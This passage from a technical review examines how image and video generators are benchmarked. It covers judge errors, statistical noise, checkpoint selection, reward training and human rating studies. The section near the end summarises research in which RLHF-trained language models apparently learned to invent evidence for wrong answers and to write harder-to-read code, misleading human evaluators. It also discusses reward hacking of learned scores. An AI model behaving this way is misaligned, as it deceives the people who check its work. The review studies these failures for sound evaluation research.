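| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 5.4 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1 Dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
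| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The gap between GenEval and human scores is about 3 points or less for the two oldest generators and 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Errors this large can reverse a ranking. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini scored 5.4 points higher than Bagel in human ratings but 3.4 points lower on GenEval. If training changed a generator's images from ones like Bagel's to ones like Gemini's, its benchmark score would fall and the dual-metric test would reject a real improvement.

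The gap also makes the benchmark look less saturated than it is. With rewriting, people accepted at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four strongest generators, so each can gain at most about 5 points. GenEval scored the same generators between 79.6 and 87.2, which suggests that 13 to 20 points remain. A developer who gains ten of those points must have done so largely by making images that the detector recognises more easily. Flow-GRPO reached 95%, higher than any GenEval score in the audit, so some of its gain may have come this way, although Bhatnagar's human checks show that much of it was real.

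### Why the gap grew

Kamath and colleagues attribute the detector's errors to its training photographs from COCO, in which dining tables usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. The detector recognized the table in Stable Diffusion 2.1's picture but labelled the one in Bagel's picture a bench. GenEval's position rule also causes errors. It limits how far two objects' bounding boxes may overlap, so it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table.

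Part of the growth would have happened even if the detector had stayed equally accurate. Suppose the judge is wrong on a share e of the correct images and on the same share of the incorrect ones. If people accept a share h of all images, then

people's score − benchmark score = h − [h(1 − e) + (1 − h)e] = e(2h − 1)

When half the images are correct, the two kinds of error cancel. As generators improve, there are more correct images to reject wrongly and fewer incorrect ones to accept wrongly, so the gap widens. With e = 0.17, the overall error rate when GenEval came out, the formula predicts gaps of −2.6 points for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 14.7 points for Gemini. Its predictions are within 4 points of all eight gaps in the table.

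A constant error rate can't fully explain these gaps, though. People gave Qwen-Image and Gemini almost the same score, yet their gaps were 11.0 and 17.7 points. FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium also had similar human scores, but gaps of 10.1 and 5.4. The judge evidently scores some generators' images less accurately than others'. This uneven error matters more for the dual-metric test than a constant error rate, which only shrinks a gain (a real 3 points would show up as 2). If the error depends on style, a real gain can show up as a loss.

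A later audit found many wrong rejections as well. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that turns a prompt into a checklist, then edits or regenerates the image until it passes or the budget runs out. The system scored 90.0 on GenEval. The researchers gave the 227 images that GenEval had rejected to the language model GPT-5.5, which accepted 190 (84%), including all 19 whose prompts only named one or two objects. GenEval's detector had found no carrot in one picture of a blue carrot.

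The rejection rates imply about 2,200 images in total. If GPT-5.5 was right about the 190, and every image GenEval accepted was correct, the true score would be about 98%. That is an upper estimate, because the audit covered only the rejections. The audit also relied on one model's judgments instead of people's. Two rival methods scored above 96 on the same benchmark, so the detector's errors alone don't explain why EPIC trailed them.

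### GenEval 2 and Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues built a harder replacement, GenEval 2. Its 800 prompts combine 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, with 18 attributes, nine relations and numbers from two to seven. Each prompt has three to ten *atoms*, the separate details that must be correct in the image. "Four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven. When annotators required every atom to be correct, the best generator succeeded on only 35.8% of prompts.

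The benchmark's automatic judge, Soft-TIFA, asks a multimodal model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one question per atom and records the probability p that the model gives to the right answer. For an image with N atoms, it then computes two scores:

atom-level score = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

prompt-level score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose an image of the bicycles and cows has one cow too many, so that six of the probabilities are 0.99 and the seventh is 0.05. The atom-level score is 0.86 and the prompt-level score is 0.65, but an annotator would give the image no credit at prompt level.

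This partial credit probably explains why the prompt-level score was higher than the human score for all eight generators (44.6 against 31.0 for Gemini, for example). The atom-level scores were much closer, within 2 points of the human scores for six of the eight. GenEval 2's headline score therefore errs in the opposite direction from GenEval's, and it isn't the percentage of images that are correct.

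Soft-TIFA ranks images well. Its prompt-level score is higher for a randomly chosen correct image than for a randomly chosen incorrect one 94.5% of the time. The figure is 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question about the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether these judges drift by running both methods with three successive versions of the Qwen model. With VQAScore, each version did well on generators older than itself and worse on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's accuracy fell less, perhaps because simple questions about single objects are less sensitive to changes in style. This result is better evidence of drift than the growing gap on GenEval, because the ranking measure used here doesn't depend on how many images are correct. But all eight generators came out before Qwen3-VL, GenEval 2's current judge, so the study could not test that judge on newer generators.

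A company that owns a judge model can also change it without warning. Several benchmarks use GPT-4o, which OpenAI has updated repeatedly, so last year's baseline may not be comparable with this year's result. Kamath and colleagues recommend open models for this reason. An evaluator who has to use a closed judge can at least score the starting and trained models on the same day.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) takes another approach to the judge's errors. Its benchmark has 801 very hard prompts, such as a request for 23 dice that add up to 131. A multimodal model marks each die in the image, and an ordinary program counts the marks and adds the numbers. The best image generator tested, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement on only 23.9% of the tasks scored, so scores still have plenty of room to rise.

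GenOlympiad drops a task for a generator if marking still fails after several attempts, which can happen when objects overlap or lettering is illegible. A training run that made lettering worse could therefore have its worst images removed from the average. Anyone using GenOlympiad in a dual-metric test should report the share of dropped tasks before and after training.

### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, a benchmark score depends partly on luck. If each of n prompts gets one image, which either passes or fails, a score of p has a standard error of

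√(p(1 − p) / n)

A GenEval score of 80% on its 553 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points. The difference between two such scores, measured independently, has a standard error of 2.4 points, so a gain would need to be about 4.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. According to Kamath and colleagues, papers usually report GenEval gains of 2 to 3 points, which is about one standard error of the difference.

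Mun and colleagues measured part of this noise by running four methods on the same 240 GenEval 2 prompts with five different random seeds. The standard deviation of the score across seeds was 1.9 points for plain generation and ranged from 0.7 to 2.6 points for the other three methods. Because the prompts stayed the same, these figures do not include the variation that comes from the choice of prompts.

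Drawing several images per prompt reduces only the luck of the individual image. With k images per prompt,

variance of the score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / k) / n

At a score of 80%, the two variances add up to 0.16. If they are equal, using four images per prompt instead of one lowers the standard error from 1.7 to 1.3 points, and only more prompts can bring it below 1.2. Neither more images nor more prompts would remove a bias in the judge, such as GenEval's 17.7 points for Gemini.

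A *paired comparison* gets more out of the same images. Both models receive the same prompts, so a hard prompt tends to lower both scores and has less effect on the difference. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the trained model succeeds, and c the share on which only the starting model does. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

Here is a rise from 80% to 82.5% on 553 prompts, under three assumptions about how often the two models get the same result:

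| Same result on | b | c | Standard error of the gain | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69.5% of prompts (independent) | 16.5% | 14.0% | 2.3 points | 1.1 |
| 90% of prompts | 6.25% | 3.75% | 1.3 points | 1.9 |
| 95% of prompts | 3.75% | 1.25% | 0.9 points | 2.6 |

The same 2.5-point gain is unremarkable in the first row and fairly convincing in the last. Using the same starting noise for both models should make their results agree more often, at least while training hasn't changed the generator much. If there are several images per prompt, the evaluator should average each model's results for each prompt, then analyze the 553 differences between the models. Treating four images of one prompt as four independent tests would usually make the result look more certain than it is.

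A small gain can fail to reach statistical significance even in a paired test. On the 600 prompts of UniGenBench++, a later version of UniGenBench, EPIC scored 83.3% and plain generation 81.1%. Mun and colleagues found no significant difference between them in a paired test corrected for the number of methods compared.

Noise is an even bigger problem for the tolerant rule, with its margin m. If the measured score is unchanged and the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, the true score could still easily have fallen by 2 points. We can conclude that the loss is smaller than m only if the whole range of plausible changes lies above −m. Without this requirement, a noisy benchmark makes the rule easier to pass because real losses are harder to detect.

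### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers usually save many checkpoints of the generator during training and may report the one with the best benchmark score. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average. With a standard error of 1.7 points, that is 3.2 points, which is more than the typical published gain.

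The noise of different checkpoints isn't really independent, because they share the same prompts and neighbouring checkpoints make similar images. If every pair of scores has correlation r, the expected excess shrinks to

1.87 × √(1 − r) standard errors

At r = 0.75 it halves to 1.6 points. But correlation doesn't make a false pass rarer under the strict rule. If training has achieved nothing and the starting model's score is correlated with the others to the same degree, each of the 21 models is equally likely to score highest, so at least one of the 20 checkpoints will beat the starting model 95% of the time.

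Checkpoints usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true differences between them are as large as the noise, about half of the winner's lead over the average checkpoint is luck.

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Splitting GenEval in two would raise the standard error from 1.7 to 2.4 points, so it is better to choose on extra prompts written from the benchmark's template and keep the official ones for the final score. Generating new images from the official prompts for the winning checkpoint would remove only part of the luck, because the checkpoint may also have scored highest because it happens to suit those prompts.

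### Why repeated use spoils a benchmark

Developers also use benchmark scores to set the learning rate, the KL penalty and the mix of rewards. Each decision then depends on earlier results, and false gains add up faster than they would from a single choice among finished models. Suppose a developer tries ten changes to the training recipe, one after another, and keeps every change that raises the score. None makes any difference on average over all possible prompts, but each randomly raises or lowers the score on the official prompts, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Each trial adds 0.4 points on average, so after ten trials the benchmark score has risen by 4 points and the generator is no better. Picking the best of ten independent models with the same noise would have added only 1.5 points.

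Statisticians can correct for running many tests if the list of tests is fixed in advance. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon in which researchers test enough colours of jelly bean to find one that appears to be linked to acne. The usual corrections work there because the colours can be counted. They don't apply when each test depends on the results of earlier ones, because the list can't be fixed in advance.

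Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to reuse a test set safely, called Thresholdout. The developer has free use of a training set but can consult the test set, or *holdout*, only through a program:

1. The developer submits a question, such as the generator's success rate, and the program computes the answer on both sets.
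2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which the program blurs with random noise, it returns the answer from the training set. The developer learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout's answer with noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise limits how much the answers can reveal about any single item in the holdout, an idea that comes from methods for protecting personal data. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that uncover overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. A later paper, *The Generic Holdout*, counts this kind of limit as a weakness. It describes the method as allowing only quadratically many questions and proposes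 a framework meant to allow far more.

With Thresholdout, the developer gets noisy answers, can't detect small discrepancies and may run out of budget. The guarantee also requires a very large holdout. To answer 100 questions with a budget of 10, and have every answer within 5 points of the truth with 95% probability, the theorem requires about 55 million prompts. If the 100 questions are fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,700 for the same accuracy. The constants in the proof are very conservative, and a developer could run Thresholdout with much less noise, but the formal guarantee would then no longer apply to a benchmark of ordinary size.

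Benchmark owners could adopt part of this idea, though without the guarantee, by keeping some prompts private, limiting how often each developer may submit a model, and returning only a verdict. Dwork and colleagues' second method, SparseValidate, returns only a yes or no and uses up its budget only when the check fails. That would suit the dual-metric test, which checks whether the benchmark score fell by more than m. But the prompts of GenEval and GenEval 2 are public, so developers can test against them as often as they like.

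### From benchmark to reward

Training a generator on a benchmark's own judge fits it to the benchmark much faster than repeatedly checking its score does. GenEval appeared in 2023, and by 2025 the Flow-GRPO paper was using it as both a training reward and the main test. *Understanding vs. Generation* (2026) reused Flow-GRPO's reward for GenEval and trained for two newer benchmarks, GenEval++ and TIIF, with rewards computed by the multimodal model Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

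GenEval 2 became a reward even sooner. Kamath and colleagues published it in December 2025, and in June 2026 Ping, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-DPPO*, trained on it. Their method changes the safeguard that keeps each training update small. Each step of image generation draws from a bell curve, so one can calculate exactly how far an update has moved that step:

KL = ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² / (2σ²)

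Here μ is the centre of the curve before or after the update and σ is its width. Flow-GRPO's safeguard instead compares how probable one sampled result is before and after the update, which is much noisier. Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if the KL is already above a limit and the update seems likely to push it higher.

Training used 20,000 prompts generated from GenEval 2's template, and testing used the 800 official prompts, with Soft-TIFA as the judge for both. The table shows results for the generator FLUX.2 Klein 9B, trained on GenEval 2 alone. The last three columns come from a separate set of prompts and from scorers not used in training. CPS is a different way of adding noise during generation.

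| Training method | GenEval 2 | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 | 0.254 |
| Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 | 0.264 |
| Flow-CPS | 82.7 | 21.15 | 0.267 | 0.275 |
| GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 | 0.230 |
| Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 | 0.278 |
| Flow-DPPO with CPS | 92.6 | 20.79 | 0.272 | 0.265 |

The best run's 92.6 is more than twice Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 44.6 on the same scale, but it is hard to tell how much better the images are. Kamath and colleagues checked Soft-TIFA against human judgments on eight generators, none of them trained to raise its score, and it may be less accurate on images from a generator that was. These runs also used no guidance. If the starting score came from unguided images too, part of the rise may only make up for the missing guidance.

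GenEval 2 also can't separate Flow-CPS from GRPO-Guard, since their scores are only 0.1 points apart. The other three scorers separate them easily, as their scores all rose under Flow-CPS and fell well below the starting model's under GRPO-Guard. So when GenEval 2 is the reward, a dual-metric test needs a different benchmark, and here even PickScore is informative. Ping and colleagues report that these held-out scores rose early in training and then declined under every method, so the values in the table are probably below their peaks.

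In a second set of runs, the reward also included PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP. PickScore on the separate prompts then reached 22.97, while the best GenEval 2 score was only 57.7. The paper's tables label the results on these prompts "out-of-domain" in both sets of runs. The label fits the prompts, but the second set optimises directly for these scorers, so a higher score is no longer independent evidence of better images.

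### New prompts or a new judge

The runs with new prompts test whether the generator generalises beyond its training prompts, while the runs with a new judge test whether the first judge's scores are reliable.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same judge | Memorised prompts; skill limited to familiar objects or wording | Images that exploit the judge's errors |
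| Same images, new judge | Images that exploit the first judge's errors | Skill limited to the benchmark's kind of prompt; errors that both judges share |
| New prompts, new judge | Either problem, without showing which | Errors that both judges share |

New prompts are a stronger test the more they differ from the training prompts. GenEval 2's official prompts use the same template, objects and attributes as Ping and colleagues' training prompts, so a good score on them mainly rules out memorisation of whole prompts. For the shortest prompts, it may not rule out even that. Only 4,320 prompts can be made from a number, an attribute and an object, such as "two metal toys", so a training set of 20,000 could contain some of the official ones unless the developers remove them. Flow-GRPO's test on new kinds of object was more demanding, though it used the same kind of detector.

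Running a new judge on existing images takes little compute because no new images are needed. If the gain shrinks, the old judge may have overrated it, or the new one may be less sensitive. An evaluator can tell these apart by applying both judges to two ordinary generators of different quality. Suppose the old judge scores the two generators 20 points apart and the new one scores them 15 apart. If a training gain falls from 20 points under the old judge to 3 under the new one, lower sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

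In the Pref-GRPO paper, Wang and colleagues trained on pairwise preferences and tested on three benchmarks with different judges: UniGenBench, GenEval and T2I-CompBench. They report better prompt match, including a rise of 5.84 points on UniGenBench. A trick that exploits the preference model is unlikely to also work on all of these judges. But the three benchmarks mostly test prompt match, so they could all fail to detect oversaturation, as UniGenBench did in the HPSv3 run on FLUX.

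## Human judgment as the deciding measurement

A person comparing two images side by side will often notice oversaturated colours at once, but adding more benchmarks for prompt match won't reveal them. A human study is most useful where automatic scores leave the question open. When several scores agree suspiciously well, human ratings can show whether the scores share an error. In the runs by Shen and colleagues, three held-out learned scores rose with the reward while people gave the images slightly fewer top grades. Human ratings can also show which score to believe when scores conflict. Bhatnagar's two automatic judges gave conflicting results on whether the trained generator was ahead, and human checks showed that it was.

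### Designing the comparison

To test a gain, the evaluator has to compare the trained generator with the one it started from. Both models generate an image for each prompt, preferably from the same starting noise, and a rater who doesn't know which model made which image picks the better one. The evaluator should draw the prompts at random before anyone sees the images and vary which model's image appears on the left.

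*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains a video generator on feedback from a multimodal model that stays fixed during training. To compare the trained model with the starting model, 16 annotators viewed three pairs of videos for each of 200 randomly drawn prompts, which gave 9,600 judgments. The comparisons were blind, and the videos in each pair used matched random seeds. Annotators judged only how well each video matched its text prompt. They preferred the trained model's video 29% of the time and the starting model's 17% of the time, and called the other 54% ties.

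The ties show that people usually saw no difference, which a forced choice would have hidden by turning many of those votes into near coin flips. VideoAlign, applied to the same two models, rated the trained one better in 53.3% of pairs and the starting one better in 35.7%, so it produced far fewer ties than people did. Papers also need to state how they count ties, because the human votes give a win rate of 63% if ties are dropped and 56% if each counts as half a win. Offering "both good" and "both bad" as separate answers helps too, since a tie between two bad images means something different to a developer than a tie between two good ones.

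Raters need separate questions for prompt match and visual quality. If one question covers both, a beautiful image that ignores the prompt may win, and the evaluator won't be able to tell why from the votes. Raters who compare one image from each model also can't see the kind of loss of variety that occurred in Flow-GRPO's PickScore run. To detect it, the evaluator could show them four images from each model for the same prompt and ask which set they would rather choose from.

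### How precise the votes are

Suppose that n independent comparisons have no ties, and that raters prefer the trained model in a share p of them. The 95% margin of error is then about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 200 comparisons and an even split, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points either side. A 55% win rate from 200 votes is therefore compatible with no preference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 55%, an evaluator needs about 780 independent comparisons.

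Votes on the same prompt aren't independent, because a prompt on which the trained model happens to fail produces a whole batch of votes against it. If each prompt receives m votes, and two votes on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the formula used earlier for correlated judges gives the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ten raters each vote on the same 20 prompts, and ρ is 0.2. Their 200 votes carry as much information as about 71 independent ones, so the margin of error grows from 7 points to nearly 12. Collecting one vote on each of 200 prompts would avoid this loss. Votes by the same rater are also correlated, because people have consistent tastes, so using only a few raters adds further uncertainty.

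In the *Diffusion-DRF* study, each of the 200 prompts received 48 votes. Even if all 48 votes on each prompt had agreed, and so counted as only one independent vote, the trained model's 12-point lead would have a margin of error of about 9 points. The lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen, though it could still partly reflect the tastes of the 16 annotators.

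### What three recent studies can support

Three recent papers use human votes to support their methods, but they compare different things. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with a method that reduces noise in the training updates. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) leaves the generator unchanged and optimises the noise each image is generated from, as ReNO does, with a penalty for departing from the generator's usual images. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes training the video generator Cosmos-Predict2.5 on VideoAlign.

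| Study | What people compared the new model or method with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Models trained with two other methods | 51.4% of votes, against 29.4% and 19.2% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Images from a rival noise-optimisation method, DNO | 80.30% win rate |
| NVIDIA | The model before reinforcement learning | Trained model preferred on average in every setting |

Xu, Zhang and colleagues had eight evaluators judge images from 30 prompts on visual quality, prompt match and aesthetic preference, without knowing which method had made them. The paper combines the three criteria into one vote share per method. The shares are consistent with 720 votes, one per evaluator, prompt and criterion, but the paper doesn't give the number. If ρ is 0.2, the new method's 22-point lead over the runner-up, GRPO-Guard, would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so the new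 method is probably the best of the three.

The paper also concludes that the reward gains "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization". The votes can't support that, because voters weren't shown images from the starting model. All three models they compared had been trained on PickScore, and all three could have become worse than the original, with the new method's images degrading least. The votes also contain a hint of over-optimisation. Of the two rival methods, DiffusionNFT came closer to the new method's PickScore in the paper's training comparisons, but GRPO-Guard got more votes.

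*MIRA*, by contrast, shows clearly that one high reward was inflated. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 and prompts naming an animal, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04, while MIRA raised it only to 5.65. One of DNO's high-scoring images for "generate an image of a fly" contained no fly. Zhai and colleagues showed 100 volunteers pairs of images in random order and asked which they would prefer to get, given their own trade-off between faithfulness and aesthetics. "Neither/both" counted as half a win. MIRA won 80.30%, so DNO's extra 3.4 points did not mean better images.

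It is much less certain that MIRA's own gain of 0.28 points was real. Its images were compared with the unoptimised generator's only by GPT-4o, which preferred MIRA's for 60% of the 45 animals, with a margin of error of about 15 points. Two further human studies used larger generators and HPSv2 as the reward. MIRA won 55.75% of comparisons against DNO in one and 63.35% against ReNO in the other. If 100 volunteers judged 50 pairs in each study and ρ was 0.2, the margin of error was about 6 points, so the true split against DNO could be even.

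NVIDIA trained two versions of its 2-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and had people compare videos from before and after the training. For the version that became the final release, the VideoAlign total rose from 1.23 to 1.74 when the input was text alone and from 0.24 to 0.45 when it included an image. People preferred the trained model's videos on average in all cases. This before-and-after comparison is good evidence that training on VideoAlign improved the generator, which the votes in the other two papers cannot show. NVIDIA also trained on ordinary video data at the same time and credits this with reducing reward hacking.

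NVIDIA's account of the Cosmos result omits the number of voters and videos. Annotators considered realism, visual quality, consistency over time and match to the input, but gave one overall preference. For the final version with image input, VideoAlign's prompt-match score stayed at 1.57 and the whole gain came from motion and visual quality. Separate votes on each criterion could have shown whether people saw the same pattern.

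A run trained past its peak can lose much of its best gain and still clearly beat the starting model, so a win over that model doesn't rule out this kind of over-optimisation. To detect the decline, people also have to compare the final model with an earlier checkpoint. The GDRO user study did something close to this by including two stages of Flow-GRPO training, and the later stage won fewer than half as many quality votes as the earlier one.

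### When people's standards move

Human ratings from different years may not be comparable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The study used only the 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, in which neither model had changed versions.

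For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average base of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The share also rose among votes from the same people, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise either, since it was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. It is unclear from the data whether people wanted better answers or had become better at noticing flaws.

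During 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no upward or downward trend. That share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when people cast few votes. The stability in 2024 is a good reason to base a human study on paired comparisons. If the same raters see the starting and trained models' images in random order over the same few weeks, a shift in their standards affects both models and mostly cancels out.

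Sometimes an evaluator needs absolute ratings from different dates, for example to find out whether the share of acceptable images has risen since last year. The remedy is to keep a fixed set of reference images and have people rate it again each time:

corrected change = change in the new ratings − change in the reference ratings

Suppose that in January raters accept 70% of a generator's images and 70% of the reference set. In July they accept 72% of the retrained generator's images but only 60% of the same reference set. The raw improvement is 2 points, but the improvement relative to the reference set is 12 points.

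Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this kind of correction on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction worked because the drift was largely the same for all the models. It would work less well if raters became stricter about a fault, such as glossy skin, that was common in the new images but rare in the reference set.

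These votes are on chat answers, and the standards of people who rate images may change faster or slower. If those standards change, learned rewards trained on pass-or-fail labels, as SoliReward was, will still reflect the standards people had when they gave the labels. Rewards trained on choices between pairs should be less affected.

### When people approve wrong answers

The errors of human raters and the learned reward can also be correlated, in the sense used earlier for two automatic scores, because the reward is trained to imitate human judgments. If people tend to believe confident arguments, the reward may favour such arguments too. Training on it can then raise both the reward and people's approval without improving the answers.

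In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge language models' outputs from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training on a learned reward. They used 250 questions from each of two tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the stories, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

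| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward fitted to general chat preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Stories, reward fitted to judgments of such arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. On questions that both models got wrong, evaluators approved the trained model's answer more often, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. In the second row, evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to invent evidence for wrong answers and to write programs that were harder to read.

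A later reply by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on how much of this would happen under ordinary training. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the story at all. A language model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, although their paper doesn't mention this.

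Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in the first row's setting with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept the new model and the reasoning but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the full stories mattered a great deal. But accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline was fragile even when the stories were shortened and hidden.

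The reply weakens the 2024 paper as evidence that standard training teaches models to mislead, but it has less bearing on whether people would notice if a model did. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original evaluators had the passage and a financial reason to be careful, yet they approved many more wrong answers after the models were trained. Their three-minute checks were a poor defence against misleading arguments, whatever caused the models to make them.

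### Appearance and correctness

For an image's appearance, true quality is close to what people prefer after a good look. A blinded vote measures that preference fairly directly, apart from biases such as favoring attractive faces. But correctness doesn't depend on preference. Someone who asked for 23 dice adding up to 131 may choose a picture whose dice add up to 128, because few people will do the sum. Counts, spelling and facts in a diagram therefore need an objective check rather than a general preference vote.

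People can still do such a check if the task requires them to inspect the image. An evaluator could have raters count the dice or copy out the lettering before they see the prompt, then have a program compare their answers with it. The annotators in the GenEval audit answered a similarly definite question and exposed the errors of GenEval's own detector. When a program does the checking, a limited number of raters can often help most by reviewing a random sample of its verdicts, including those on images it accepted.
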